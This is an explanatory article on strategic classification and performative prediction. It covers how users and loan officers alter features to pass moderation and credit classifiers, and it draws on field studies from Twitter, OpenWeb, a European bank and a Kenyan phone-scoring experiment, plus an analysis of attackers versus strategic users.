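# Rejected users who change their features and resubmit: how a deployed classifier reshapes its own training data

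## How a classifier's rejections change the data it is trained on

Institutions use classifiers, models that sort cases into classes, to decide which posts to publish, which loans to grant and which applicants to interview. A rejected user changes whatever is easy to change and resubmits. The institution stores the new submission and trains its next classifier on the enlarged records. Two overlapping fields study this loop. Strategic classification treats it as a game between an institution and the people it classifies. Performative prediction, which dates from 2020, covers every case in which deploying a model changes the data that arrive afterwards.

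Suppose a social platform's moderation model gives a post a high probability of breaking the community guidelines, and the platform blocks it. The user thinks this is unfair, replaces a few words with near-synonyms, and resubmits the post with its point unchanged. The model now predicts a lower probability, and the post goes up. The platform has two records of the same opinion, and the second wording exists only because the first was blocked. Both go into the training data at the next retraining. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) use this as their motivating case in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*. They write that blocked users usually repost the same content in different words, which is plausible, but they did not measure it.

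The process is slower for loans. An applicant has a steady monthly income and seven open credit lines (credit cards, overdrafts and similar accounts). The bank's model predicts too high a risk of default, so the bank rejects her. She closes two of the lines and reapplies with five. Her income and ability to repay have not changed, but the bank now approves the loan. It records her application with five credit lines and, some years later, whether she repaid. Unless the bank links the two applications, that record doesn't show that she once had seven.

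*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes the retraining data as a mixture, in which a share α represents people before any response and the remaining 1 − α represents rejected people after they changed their features. A model fitted to this mixture can have a different decision boundary, so an applicant whose changes would have satisfied the old model may be rejected by the new one.

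### Features, labels and distributions

The *features*, written x, are what the institution knows about a submission, such as the words of a post or an applicant's income, age and credit lines. The *true label*, y, is what the institution wants to predict, such as whether the post breaks the guidelines or the borrower will default. A model with parameters θ uses x to make a prediction f(x), and a *decision rule* accepts or rejects the submission based on that prediction, for instance by rejecting every applicant whose predicted default risk exceeds a threshold.

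A *strategic feature* is one the user can easily change without changing the true label. Examples are wording in moderation and, according to Mofakhami and colleagues, the number of open credit lines and loans in lending. A *non-strategic feature*, such as monthly income, is one the user cannot easily change, and it is often a cause of the label. The distinction is partly a matter of degree. In the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out that a second job can raise an income a little, the number of past loans can only go up, and nobody can change a date of birth. The definition of a strategic feature also combines ease of change with irrelevance to the label, although a feature can have one without the other.

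Supervised learning, the standard way to train a classifier, looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss, where the loss is a number for how wrong a prediction is:

θ\* = argmin over θ of E[ loss(x, y; θ) ], with (x, y) drawn from D

D is a fixed distribution over pairs of features and labels, and it does not depend on θ. This assumption is harmless when classifying galaxies, because galaxies don't change in response to their labels. Ordinary testing also relies on it, since examples held back from the training data are a fair sample of future cases only if D stays the same. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey, traces doubts about applying the assumption to people back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a forecast with enough authority would cause activity that changed the outcome it predicted.

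Dropping the assumption requires three more terms. The *base distribution* is the joint distribution of features and labels before any classifier is deployed. The *distribution map*, written D(θ), assigns to each deployed model θ the distribution of data that follows its deployment. The *induced distribution* is the map's output for one particular model. In the loan case, the applicant has seven credit lines in the base distribution and five in the distribution induced by the bank's model. The base distribution is somewhat idealised, since a bank that has screened applicants for decades has no records from before screening began.

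### The strategic classification game

The older field of strategic classification explains why people change their features. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from a finding that the number of books in a household correlates strongly with a child's success at school. If an admissions office used that number as a feature, parents would soon buy books they didn't read to improve their children's chances of admission. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a goal.

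Their game has two players, Jury (the institution) and Contestant (the user). Jury publishes a classifier f, whose output is +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Contestant, who knows f, may then change the features from x to some x′ at a cost c(x, x′) that both players know. The *best response* is

Δ(x) = argmax over x′ of [ f(x′) − c(x, x′) ]

The user chooses the feature values, possibly the current ones, that maximize the benefit of the decision minus the cost of changing to them. Jury succeeds when its decision on the changed features matches the true label of the original features, so the game assumes that changing the features does not change the label.

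Acceptance is worth +1 to a user and rejection −1, so moving from rejection to acceptance gains exactly 2. If keeping the same features has zero cost, accepted users don't change theirs. A user facing rejection moves to the acceptable x′ with the lowest cost if that cost is less than 2, and otherwise does nothing.

Suppose a bank accepts anyone with at most five credit lines. An applicant's payoff is 1 if accepted and −1 if rejected, minus 0.8 for each line closed. Someone with seven lines closes two, because the resulting payoff of 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 is better than −1. Someone with eight would have to close three, for a payoff of 1 − 2.4 = −1.4, and so closes none. The induced distribution has a cluster of applicants at exactly five lines and nobody at six or seven.

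If five lines really was the border between good and bad risks, the bank can anticipate these changes and publish a cut-off of three. Applicants with four or five lines will close one or two to qualify, while an applicant with six won't find it worthwhile to close three. The bank then makes no mistakes, but creditworthy applicants with four or five lines bear a cost of 0.8 or 1.6 to get loans that the looser rule would have given them without closing any lines.

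Finding such a rule can be harder than this. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable accuracy when the cost of a change is a price difference between two states, like the price of going from 50 books to 100. They prove that for arbitrary costs, even finding a good approximation is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

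The game differs from the cases of the rejected post and the refused loan applicant in two ways. First, Contestant works out what the decision will be and moves before it is made, whereas the post's author and the loan applicant move after a rejection. Second, Contestant knows the classifier, while institutions often keep theirs secret to prevent gaming, especially in credit scoring. Hardt and colleagues doubt that this secrecy holds up, because outsiders can learn about a classifier from its outcomes. A rejection is one such outcome, though not a very informative one.

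### From one game to any model-dependent distribution

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) keeps the loss function of supervised learning but replaces the fixed data distribution D with D(θ), which depends on the model's parameters θ. Changing the model therefore changes both the loss and the distribution over which it is averaged. The definition does not require a game, a cost function or a rational user, so it covers traffic forecasts that send drivers onto a quiet road and make it busy, as well as loan applicants.

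Strategic classification becomes one distribution map among many, and Perdomo and colleagues give the recipe for sampling from it. Draw a person (x, y) from the base distribution, replace x with the best response to the deployed model, and keep y. In their credit simulation the benefit to an applicant falls in proportion to the model's risk score, and the cost grows with the square of the change. Setting the marginal benefit equal to the marginal cost gives a simple formula for the strategic features:

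x′ = x − εθ

Here θ is the model's weights on those features, and ε is larger when they are easier to change. With a weight of 0.4 and ε = 2, every applicant lowers the feature by 0.8, even those the bank would have accepted anyway, because in this version a lower score always benefits them. With Hardt and colleagues' all-or-nothing payoff, only the applicants just beyond the boundary changed their features, so the two kinds of best response produce quite different data.

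The definition is general, but it assigns each model a single distribution, D(θ), so deploying the same model twice must produce the same distribution of data, whatever the bank deployed in between. It also doesn't specify how long people take to respond. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that drivers with a navigation system respond within hours, while borrowers possibly take years because they learn only gradually what a lender's model rewards.

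### A change in the features and a change in their meaning

An induced distribution can differ from the base distribution in p(x), the frequency of each combination of features, in p(y|x), the probability of each label given the features, or in both. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls a change in p(x) alone *covariate shift* and a change in p(y|x) *concept shift*.

In an invented example of resubmission, a bank has 1,000 applicants. Of these, 600 have few credit lines and default at 10%, while 400 have many and default at 30%. The bank deploys a model that penalises applicants for having many credit lines.

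| What happens after deployment | Few lines | Default rate | Many lines | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base distribution) | 600 | 10% | 400 | 30% |
| 200 people close lines; their risk stays at 30% | 800 | 15% | 200 | 30% |
| 200 people close lines; their risk falls to 10% | 800 | 10% | 200 | 30% |
| Nobody closes lines; the bank charges the 400 more interest | 600 | 10% | 400 | 35% |

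In the second row, the newcomers add 60 defaults to the group's existing 60, so 120 of 800 borrowers default, or 15%. Both p(x) and p(y|x) have changed. In the third row, closing a line makes a borrower safer, and only p(x) changes. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) prove the general result in *Causal Strategic Classification*. When features correlate with the label but don't cause it, the new p(y|x) is a weighted average over everyone who ended up at x, wherever they started, so it generally changes when p(x) does. When the features cause the label and are independent of any causes the institution cannot observe, p(y|x) stays fixed.

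As the second row shows, people who keep their old risk while adopting someone else's features change what those features predict, unless the two groups had the same risk to begin with. Many readers expect the reverse, that gaming changes only the features and real improvement changes what they predict. König and colleagues summarise Horowitz and Rosenfeld's result this way in their review of earlier work.

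In the last row, users do not act strategically. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that charges higher interest to customers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) shows that introducing a predictor can change p(y|x) in this way without changing p(x).

How the bank can use its old records depends on which distribution has changed. If only p(x) has changed, the old default rate for people with few lines is still correct, and the bank has to adjust only for how many such people now apply. If p(y|x) has changed, the old rate is wrong for the applicants the model favours. Even then, the bank has a good reason to keep data from before deployment. Horowitz and Rosenfeld show that, for features that do not affect the label, the base distribution is enough to construct the most accurate possible classifier of the changed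 data, if the institution knows how users respond.

### The questions in order

Anyone who runs such a classifier has five questions to answer, and each depends on the ones before it.

1. **Is this happening?** Data change for many reasons, and a recession also raises default rates. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) separates *performative drift*, which a deployed model causes, from *intrinsic drift*, which has other sources, and notes that one stream of data can contain both. A shift that begins at a deployment and is concentrated in the strategic features would point towards users' responses.

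2. **How do users respond?** Best response is one assumption. Another is Mofakhami and colleagues' *resample-if-rejected* model, in which a random draw from the base distribution replaces a rejected user's features. The choice matters because it fixes the distribution map.

3. **What data result?** With a base distribution and a model of behaviour, the new p(x) is a matter of calculation. The labels are harder. Kehrenberg and colleagues observe that a bank sees the changed features at once but may wait years to find out whether the changes altered anyone's risk of default.

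4. **Does retraining settle?** A retrained model induces a distribution of its own, to which the engineers may respond by retraining again. Repeating this can lead to a *performatively stable* model, one that retraining on its own induced data would leave unchanged, or it can go back and forth without end. A single round of response cannot settle the matter, yet *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) finds that most earlier studies of strategic behaviour stop there.

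5. **Can anyone check the answer?** An institution observes D(θ) only for models that it has actually deployed. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records a distribution map from real deployments. Researchers mostly take a fixed dataset of real people and add simulated responses, so a model that looks stable in such an experiment is stable against the behaviour that the researchers wrote into it.

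## What rejected users do in content moderation and lending

Mofakhami and colleagues assumed that a blocked user rewords the post and tries again. The closest field evidence comes from two experiments in which websites warned people just before they posted an offensive message. In lending, a European bank's records show what happened after its scoring system rejected an application, although bank staff, rather than applicants, changed the applications. Other people change their behaviour before any rejection because they know or guess what a model rewards, and an experiment in Kenya measured how much they change it.

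Some of these studies can tell whether the changes affected the true label or only the features, and some can't.

### Warnings before posting

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a randomised experiment that Twitter ran between 26 February and 8 April 2021 on 219,052 users who had written an offensive reply in English. When a user tried to send a reply, an internal classifier scored the text. If the score reached a threshold, users in the treatment group saw a prompt to review the reply, with buttons to send, edit or delete it. Users in the control group saw no prompt, and their replies went up as usual. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico all worked for Twitter at the time, and Twitter paid for the research.

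OpenWeb, a company that runs comment sections for news sites, began a similar test in May 2020. The test covered more than 50,000 users and 400,000 comments on sites including AOL, Salon and Newsweek, and relied partly on Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Simon's *OpenWeb tests the impact of “nudges” in online discussions* reports the results on the company's own website, so they deserve more caution than Twitter's.

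| Response to the warning | Twitter (share of flagged replies) | OpenWeb (share of warned users) |
|---|---|---|
| Posted the same words | 69% | 36% |
| Edited the text | 22% | 34% |
| Gave up | 9% | 12% |
| Reposted by refreshing the page or replying to another comment | no such category | 18% |

Posting unchanged was safer on Twitter, where the reply was published regardless of the classifier's output. On OpenWeb's sites, the comment then went to the moderation system, which could still reject it. This probably explains some of the difference between the 69% of users who posted unchanged on Twitter and the 36% who did so on OpenWeb, but the audiences and thresholds also differed.

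Both warnings let users post anyway. If Twitter had blocked the flagged replies instead, the people who edited or gave up would presumably have done the same. The remaining 69% had no need to reword anything, and nobody knows how many would have done so after a block. The share of blocked replies that come back reworded could therefore be anywhere from 22% to 91%. Both tests also took place before chatbots that rewrite text on request were in common use, and easier rewording would tend to push the share up.

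Twitter users cancelled 11% of replies at their first prompt, and they became more likely to send replies unchanged with each further prompt.

#### What the edits changed

Katsaros and colleagues compared 100 edited replies with their original versions. They judged 37 milder, 60 equally offensive and 3 worse. Among the 60, the largest group (23 replies) had no substantive change, and in another 18 the user had disguised a swearword with asterisks or other characters. The sample is small and the coding is partly subjective. All three coders chose the same label for only 69% of the replies.

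In a larger check with similar results, outside raters read 1,113 edited replies without seeing the originals and judged 34% of them not toxic by majority vote. Two months before the experiment, raters had answered the same question about 1,929 unedited replies that met the criteria for a prompt, and judged only 5% not toxic. Editing therefore turned a toxic reply into an acceptable one in about three in ten cases. A platform would mislabel roughly a third of reworded posts if it gave each one the label of the original post, and the other two thirds if it assumed that rewording had fixed them all.

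The 5% figure is also relevant to unfairly blocked posts. Raters judged few of the flagged Twitter replies to be harmless, so although some users who saw the prompt had a legitimate grievance, they were not typical.

In Twitter's main result, users in the treatment group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group, while their total number of replies did not change significantly. This result is harder to interpret because the same classifier, at the same threshold, both triggered the prompt and counted the offensive replies. If disguising a swearword brought a reply's score below the threshold, the reply counted as an improvement.

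The same doubt applies to what people wrote later. Compared with the control group, 4.3% fewer users in the treatment group wrote a second reply that the classifier flagged, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. Some of these people may have become more polite, while others may have learned which words set off the prompt and avoided them. The scores alone aren't enough to tell these groups apart. Katsaros and colleagues also cite research on Reddit, in which users who received an explanation for a removed post had fewer posts removed afterwards. The same two explanations are possible there.

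At OpenWeb, 54% of the edits saved a comment from automatic rejection, which amounts to about 18% of the users who saw a warning. But OpenWeb measured success with its own system, and some of these comments were still waiting for a human moderator's approval. The company's staff read hundreds of edits and found that some users replaced or removed the offending words, some rewrote the comment from scratch, and some altered the spelling to get past the filter. Others edited the wrong part of the comment, apparently because they didn't know what had triggered the warning, or used the edit to complain about the warning.

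One commenter, writing about imports from China, changed "crap" to "stuff" and removed a closing jab at Democrats, but kept his argument about trade regulations. This is very close to the behaviour Mofakhami and colleagues had in mind. It also shows why the label is awkward. Removing the jab was arguably a real improvement and changing the noun was cosmetic, but both changes appear in the training data as one new text.

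### Bank staff who re-enter a rejected application

*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) examines 242,011 applications for consumer loans at a large European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. A loan officer entered the applicant's details, and the system returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). If the rating was worse than a cut-off, the system rejected the application. The officer could not overrule the rejection, but she could change the details and ask for a new rating, which the paper calls a scoring trial. There were 442,255 trials in all, including 69 for a single application.

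Officers had a reason to try again. Their bonus, worth up to a quarter of their fixed salary, depended on the number, size and terms of the loans they made and did not depend on whether customers repaid. Here is one application for a €4,000 loan, from the afternoon of 4 May 2009, when the cut-off was 11:

| Time | Recorded monthly income | Recorded liabilities | Rating | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
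| 4:03:24 | €1,900 | €23,000 | 12 | System rejects |
| 4:14:28 | €1,950 | €23,000 | 12 | System rejects |
| 4:15:00 | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Passes, but the officer turns it down |
| 4:15:31 | €1,950 | €19,000 | 12 | System rejects |
| 4:16:23 | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Bank grants the loan |

The officer reduced the applicant's recorded debt by €13,000 in 32 seconds. The officer then apparently had second thoughts, entered €19,000, saw the application fail again and went back to the number that worked. The applicant's finances and risk of default stayed the same throughout, and the applicant may have known nothing about the changes.

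#### The retries follow the cut-off

A change in the bank's policy gives better evidence about the quarter of a million applications than one example can. Until the end of 2008 the bank accepted ratings of 14 or better. On 1 January 2009, worried about the economy, it tightened the cut-off to 11 but did not change the rating formula or the officers' targets. For applications with a first rating of 12, which the new cut-off made unacceptable, the average number of trials officers ran rose from 1.93 to 2.76. For applications with a first rating of 15, which had just missed the old cut-off and now missed the new one by much more, the average fell from 3.23 to 2.73. The averages hardly changed for applications rated 1 to 10, which passed under either rule.

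In the terms of performative prediction, the bank deployed two decision rules on the same scoring model, and the archive shows part of the data that each rule induced. The recession must also have changed who applied for loans, but a general change in applicants would not make retries rise at exactly the ratings that had become unacceptable and fall at the ratings below them.

Most rejected applications stayed rejected. The counts that Berg and colleagues give for each rating add up to about 35,400 applications that failed on the first trial. By the last trial, 15.8% of these, or about 5,600, had passed. They are a small part of the whole dataset, but a bank deciding where to set its cut-off depends heavily on what it learns from cases near it.

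#### Which details the officers changed

The rating combined five scores. Four came from sources that an officer could not easily influence: a credit bureau, the applicant's age and similar facts, activity on existing accounts, and the history of earlier loans. The fifth, the financial score, used the income, costs, assets and liabilities that the officer typed in. Applications that failed on the first trial gained 0.188 on the financial score between the first trial and the last, while those that passed on the first trial gained 0.029. The other four scores barely changed in either group.

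The bank required a salary certificate for its files, so raising the recorded income carried some risk. An officer could lower the recorded liabilities without a document by leaving something out. The bank later checked a random sample of files but did not check each loan before granting it. How easily a feature can change therefore depends on what the institution verifies as well as on the applicant's circumstances.

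#### Whether extra trials predicted default

Retries can be innocent. An officer who mistypes a salary has to correct it and ask for a new rating. Berg and colleagues reasoned that honest corrections should have no systematic effect on defaults, whereas manipulation should leave the bank with riskier borrowers than their final ratings suggest. They counted defaults in the first 12 months of each loan:

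| Final rating | One or two trials | More than two trials |
|---|---|---|
| 14, when the cut-off was 14 | 7.09% | 12.15% |
| 11, when the cut-off was 11 | 7.83% | 10.11% |

In rating classes away from the cut-off, the number of trials made no significant difference. The table probably understates the gap at the cut-off, because it puts applications that passed on their second trial in the "one or two" group. Berg and colleagues also found that the first rating predicted default, while the improvement from the first rating to the last added no useful information. If the officers had been correcting mistakes, the improvement should have helped predict default.

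Some of the extra risk could still come from the kind of applicant who takes several trials, such as someone with complicated finances. Controls for loan size, customer and loan officer did not remove the effect. Default rates were also higher when officers spent less time on each trial and when the recorded costs or liabilities had gone down, and both patterns point to manipulation.

*Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), the published version, adds that manipulation was widespread and that low-performing officers did more of it towards the end of the year. It estimates that manipulation cost the bank 1.5 percentage points of return on equity.

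It is unclear how much of this applies to people who apply for themselves. The loan officer got her answer at once, could try again within seconds with little effort, and had a fee at stake. An applicant who closes two credit lines and reapplies months later has far fewer attempts and far less information about what went wrong, so the bank's retry rates are a poor estimate for ordinary borrowers. The tendency to change mostly unverified details seems more likely to hold generally, since those details are the easiest for anyone to change.

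### People who act before the decision

In Kenya, lenders offer small loans through phone apps that score applicants on how they use their phones. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes an experiment on how people would respond to such a score. The researchers built an app that recorded the timing and number of calls and texts, along with other phone use, and persuaded 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi to install it. Financial regulations kept them from making real loans, so the app paid cash instead, and it rejected no one. Each week the app announced a reward, and participants could choose whether to change their behaviour in response.

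In some weeks, the app rewarded participants for a single activity, with the activity and the amount chosen at random. In control weeks, participants had no incentive to change their behaviour. For every US cent that the app paid per text message, people sent about 25 more texts that week. For every cent paid per weekend call to someone outside their contact list, they made only 1.2 more such calls. The online appendix to the current version of the paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), puts the cost parameter at 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made. The model has the same kind of cost as Perdomo and colleagues' credit simulation, so a person's behaviour shifts by the reward divided by this parameter. A reward of one cent therefore adds about 29 texts or 2 calls. Perdomo and colleagues had to assume a value for the ε in their formula, whereas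 Björkegren and colleagues estimated it from real people's behaviour.

The estimates also vary between people. Someone at the 90th percentile of the sample found gaming about 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th, so a single ε for the whole population would be a crude approximation. The right values are also hard to guess. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including researchers and staff of the Nairobi survey centre, to predict the responses. The predictions ranked the activities fairly well but underestimated how hard they were to manipulate.

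#### When people know the rule and when they guess

In other weeks the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (the average payment was around $3) to anyone whose phone use made them look like a high earner. The model behind this challenge raised a participant's score for making calls and lowered it for sending texts. Participants could see the formula in half the design, where they also had a calculator for trying out different numbers. The model was secret in the rest.

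| | Change in calls made | Change in texts sent |
|---|---|---|
| Direction that the model rewarded | more | fewer |
| Participants who did not see the formula | −6.6 | +14.4 |
| Participants who saw the formula | +11.8 | −15.7 |

On average, people did the opposite of what the model rewarded when they didn't have the formula, and moved in the right direction when they did. This is consistent with people needing to know the classifier to respond optimally to it, but the evidence is weak because each version of the income challenge had fewer than 100 weekly observations, and none of the four changes is statistically distinguishable from zero.

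When participants could see an ordinary model's formula, its average error across three targets (income, score on an intelligence test, and overall phone activity) rose from $4.00 to $4.93. The income model was poor to begin with, explaining about 2% of the variation, so its results are weak evidence of how much accuracy a good credit model could lose.

These participants really made the calls and sent the texts, and the app recorded them correctly. But a week of extra phone calls does not raise a person's income. Because the researchers had asked about income in a survey at the start, they could separate a change in features from a change in the label. A real lender could do this only by waiting to see who repaid.

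Evidence from working lenders and governments suggests that anticipation is common outside experiments too. Björkegren and colleagues cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for a larger loan was one of the five most common reasons for saving in a digital account. It isn't clear whether such saving is cosmetic, since a borrower with savings may well be safer. Two government cases are clearer. After a census added a question about flat-screen televisions, people under-reported owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, in order to look poorer. In Colombia, the people who knew the rule were intermediaries, as at the European bank. Local officials learned the eligibility formula for a welfare programme, and the resulting manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

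### How to recognise the behaviour in the records

An operator can identify a resubmission only if it has kept the earlier submission. The European bank's official systems kept only the last trial, so anyone training a model on those records would have seen the €10,000 of liabilities but not the €23,000 entered earlier. Berg and colleagues could do their study because one rarely used risk-management system at the bank had archived every trial. A platform that discards blocked posts likewise can't identify which later posts are edited versions of them.

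If an operator stores every attempt, it can look for pairs of submissions from the same person that are close in time and nearly identical in content. For posts, the search has to compare meaning as well as wording, because users change the words to get past the classifier. It also has to cover more than one thread, because some OpenWeb users reposted a flagged comment as a reply to someone else's. The search will miss people who open a new account or go to a different bank.

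Retries alone are weak evidence of manipulation. At the European bank, even applications with the best possible rating went through about 1.5 trials on average, though their officers had no rejection to overcome. Comparing cases just short of the cut-off with cases that passed comfortably is more useful. Recording which details changed also helps, because a correction can affect any field and go in either direction, whereas the officers' changes were concentrated in the figures they entered themselves and tended to improve the rating. Short gaps between attempts are also suspicious when the change would take weeks in real life.

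OpenWeb lets publishers suspend users who try several times to post a rejected comment. The rule applies whatever the user's reason for trying again, so it also catches people who reword a harmless comment after it was blocked by mistake.

A cluster of cases just past the cut-off, as in Hardt and colleagues' game, is a sign that users are changing their features to pass, and it can be seen without linking each user's attempts. But the cluster may have been there before the classifier, because distributions have natural peaks and people like round numbers. The best check is whether the cluster moves when the cut-off moves, as the retries did at the European bank in January 2009.

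An operator that has stored every attempt can also compare the first submissions with the last. Berg and colleagues tested the first ratings for a jump at the cut-off and found none, which is consistent with officers adjusting the figures only after a rejection. A cluster just past the cut-off among first submissions would suggest that people know the rule and are anticipating it. The absence of a cluster is weaker evidence, because a user who rewords a post without knowing why the model blocked it may end up barely past the threshold or far past it.

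The most direct way to tell whether the changes were cosmetic is to compare outcomes between cases with the same final score, some accepted at the first attempt and others after resubmission. If the resubmitted cases turn out worse, as they did among loans right at the cut-off, the new features made them look safer than they were. If the two groups do equally well, the changes were probably honest corrections or real improvements. A bank learns the outcomes late, and only for the loans it granted. A platform can make the comparison within days by having raters judge a sample of accepted posts without knowing which ones were reworded.

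Comparisons between attempts don't work for people who anticipate the decision, because they submit only once. The operator instead needs to know what the same population looked like without the incentive. Björkegren and colleagues used control weeks for this. A lender would need records from before it used the feature, or from before applicants learned that the lender was using it.

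## Telling strategic users from adversarial attacks and from real improvement

An operator who notices people changing their features has to identify the kind of change, because each kind calls for a different response. A commenter who rewords a blocked post wants it published. Someone who attacks an image classifier may be satisfied with any mistake. A borrower who pays off a debt to qualify for a loan has become a safer borrower, so the bank has little reason to defend itself against her.

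The idea of an attacker comes from research on *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. For example, noise too faint for a person to notice can make a neural network label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. The usual defence is *adversarial training*, in which the trainer searches for the most damaging small alteration of each training example and fits the model to the altered version. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) point out in *Adversaries With Incentives* that the possibility of such an attack is no reason to think that anyone wants to carry it out.

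| | Strategic user | Attacker | Improving user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who changes features? | People the model rejects or would reject | Anyone, including people it would accept | People the model rejects or would reject |
| What do they want? | Acceptance | A wrong decision in either direction | Acceptance |
| How far can they go? | Until the cost exceeds the benefit | Up to a fixed distance, at no cost | Until the cost exceeds the benefit |
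| Does the true label change? | No | No | It can |
| What should the designer minimise? | Average error after people respond, judged by their original labels | Average error if every case suffers its worst possible change | Average error after people respond, judged by their new labels |

Strategic and improving users behave the same way, and only the true label distinguishes them. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) defines gaming as changing the features but not the label, and improvement as a change that can affect both. A bank therefore needs outcomes, such as the default rates that Berg and colleagues compared, to tell the two apart.

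A limit on distance only weakly separates strategic users from adversarial attacks, because strategic users can have one too. In Hardt and colleagues' game, a user whose costs rise in proportion to the change will move only up to a maximum distance. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (Filmus, Moran and colleagues, 2026) reduces the user's choice to a set of points within reach, and the user gets in if the classifier accepts at least one of them.

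Even short moves can make learning impossible. Filmus and colleagues construct a family of classifiers on a line that is very easy to learn when nobody moves, but impossible to learn from any amount of data when everyone can move the same short distance. Each classifier accepts only scattered single points, and no two accept the same point. Once people can move, each point becomes an interval, and the intervals overlap in every possible combination. No lender would use rules like these, and Filmus and colleagues also prove that learning remains possible if ordinary arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms can describe both the classifiers and the reachable points. This condition covers linear models and common neural networks.

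### The two objectives

In adversarial training, the designer looks for the parameters θ that minimise

E over (x, y) ~ D of [ max over ‖d‖ ≤ r of loss(x + d, y; θ) ]

Here x is the unaltered features of a person drawn from the base distribution D, y is that person's label, and E is the average over such people. The attacker adds a change d to the features, and its size ‖d‖ can be at most r. For each person, the max is the highest loss that any allowed change can produce. The label y does not change.

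For a population that responds to the model, the designer instead minimises

E over (x, y) ~ D(θ) of [ loss(x, y; θ) ]

This is the *performative risk*, the model's expected loss on the distribution that its deployment induces. It has no max because x is already what the person submits after responding.

The worst-case objective requires only one number about the opponent, r, while the performative risk requires the whole distribution map. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that adversarial attacks also fit the performative framework. If D(θ) is the distribution that results when an attacker moves every x to its most damaging permitted point, the two objectives are equal. Choosing between them therefore means choosing which behaviour to assume, and an invented example with a single feature shows how much this assumption matters.

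### A cut-off under gaming and under attack

Suppose a bank's applicants have scores distributed uniformly from 0 to 100, and applicants are qualified if they score 60 or above. If the bank sets its cut-off at 60 and no applicants change their features, it classifies everyone correctly.

Now suppose that acceptance is worth 10 to an applicant and each extra point costs 1, so applicants will raise their scores by up to 10 points if this gets them accepted. The higher scores don't make them more qualified. Applicants from 50 to 60 move up to 60, so the bank wrongly accepts 10% of the population. Raising the cut-off to 70 removes this error, because applicants from 60 to 70 move up to 70 and those below 60 can't reach it. But the applicants from 60 to 70, a tenth of the population, now pay 5 on average for an acceptance that used to be free.

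An attacker who can shift any score by 10 in either direction does more damage. If the cut-off is 60, the attacker can move unqualified people who score between 50 and 60 above it and qualified people who score between 60 and 70 below it, so 20% of the decisions are wrong. Moving the cut-off doesn't help. At a cut-off t between 50 and 70, the attacker gets unqualified people with scores from t − 10 to 60 accepted, which is (70 − t)% of the population, and qualified people with scores from 60 to t + 10 rejected, which is (t − 50)%. These errors add up to 20%, and the total is higher for cut-offs outside that range.

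| Cut-off | Error if nobody moves | Error with strategic users | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| 65 | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| 70 | 10% | 0% | 20% |

The cut-off of 70 works against gaming because qualified applicants want to be accepted and the bank wants to accept them, so they make the effort that separates them from everyone else. The attacker pushes these same applicants' scores down. Hardt and colleagues similarly avoid a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, because both sides benefit when a good college admits a good student.

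The fix has a general form. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, prove it for classifiers that add up weighted features and compare the total with a cut-off b, when each feature i has a constant cost αᵢ per unit of increase. Users raise whichever feature adds most to their total for its cost. The designer should keep the weights w and raise the cut-off to

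b + β · max over i of (wᵢ / αᵢ)

where β is the benefit of acceptance. In the example β is 10 and the single feature has a weight and a cost of 1, so the cut-off rises from 60 to 70.

Raising the cut-off to 70 requires a good estimate of how many points applicants can gain. If they never hear about the new cut-off, or can't raise their scores, the bank turns away qualified people who make up a tenth of the population. If they can gain 15 points instead of 10, those from 55 to 60 also reach 70 and the error is back at 5%. The approach also requires people to aim at the cut-off, whereas under Mofakhami and colleagues' random redraw an applicant at 10 could pass as easily as one at 59.

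### Spammers and other attackers with incentives

Research on attackers and research on strategic users both trace back to work on spam filtering. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models a filter and a spammer, each with their own gains and losses. The spammer gains 20 for every spam message that gets through and loses 1 for each word he adds or replaces, so he will change up to 20 words. When the filter blocks a legitimate message, its owner loses 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the version of the game, but the spammer gains nothing. The game is therefore not zero-sum, although Hardt and colleagues cite it as an example of one. By the tests above, the spammer is a strategic user, however malicious, because he wants one particular outcome and accepts a loss to get it.

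Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. With the penalty for blocking legitimate mail set at 10, an ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages in their original form and all 481 after the spammer added innocent-looking words. It missed 408 when the spammer instead replaced words with synonyms, much as the author of a blocked post does. A filter that anticipated the spammer's best move missed 93 with added words and 164 with synonyms.

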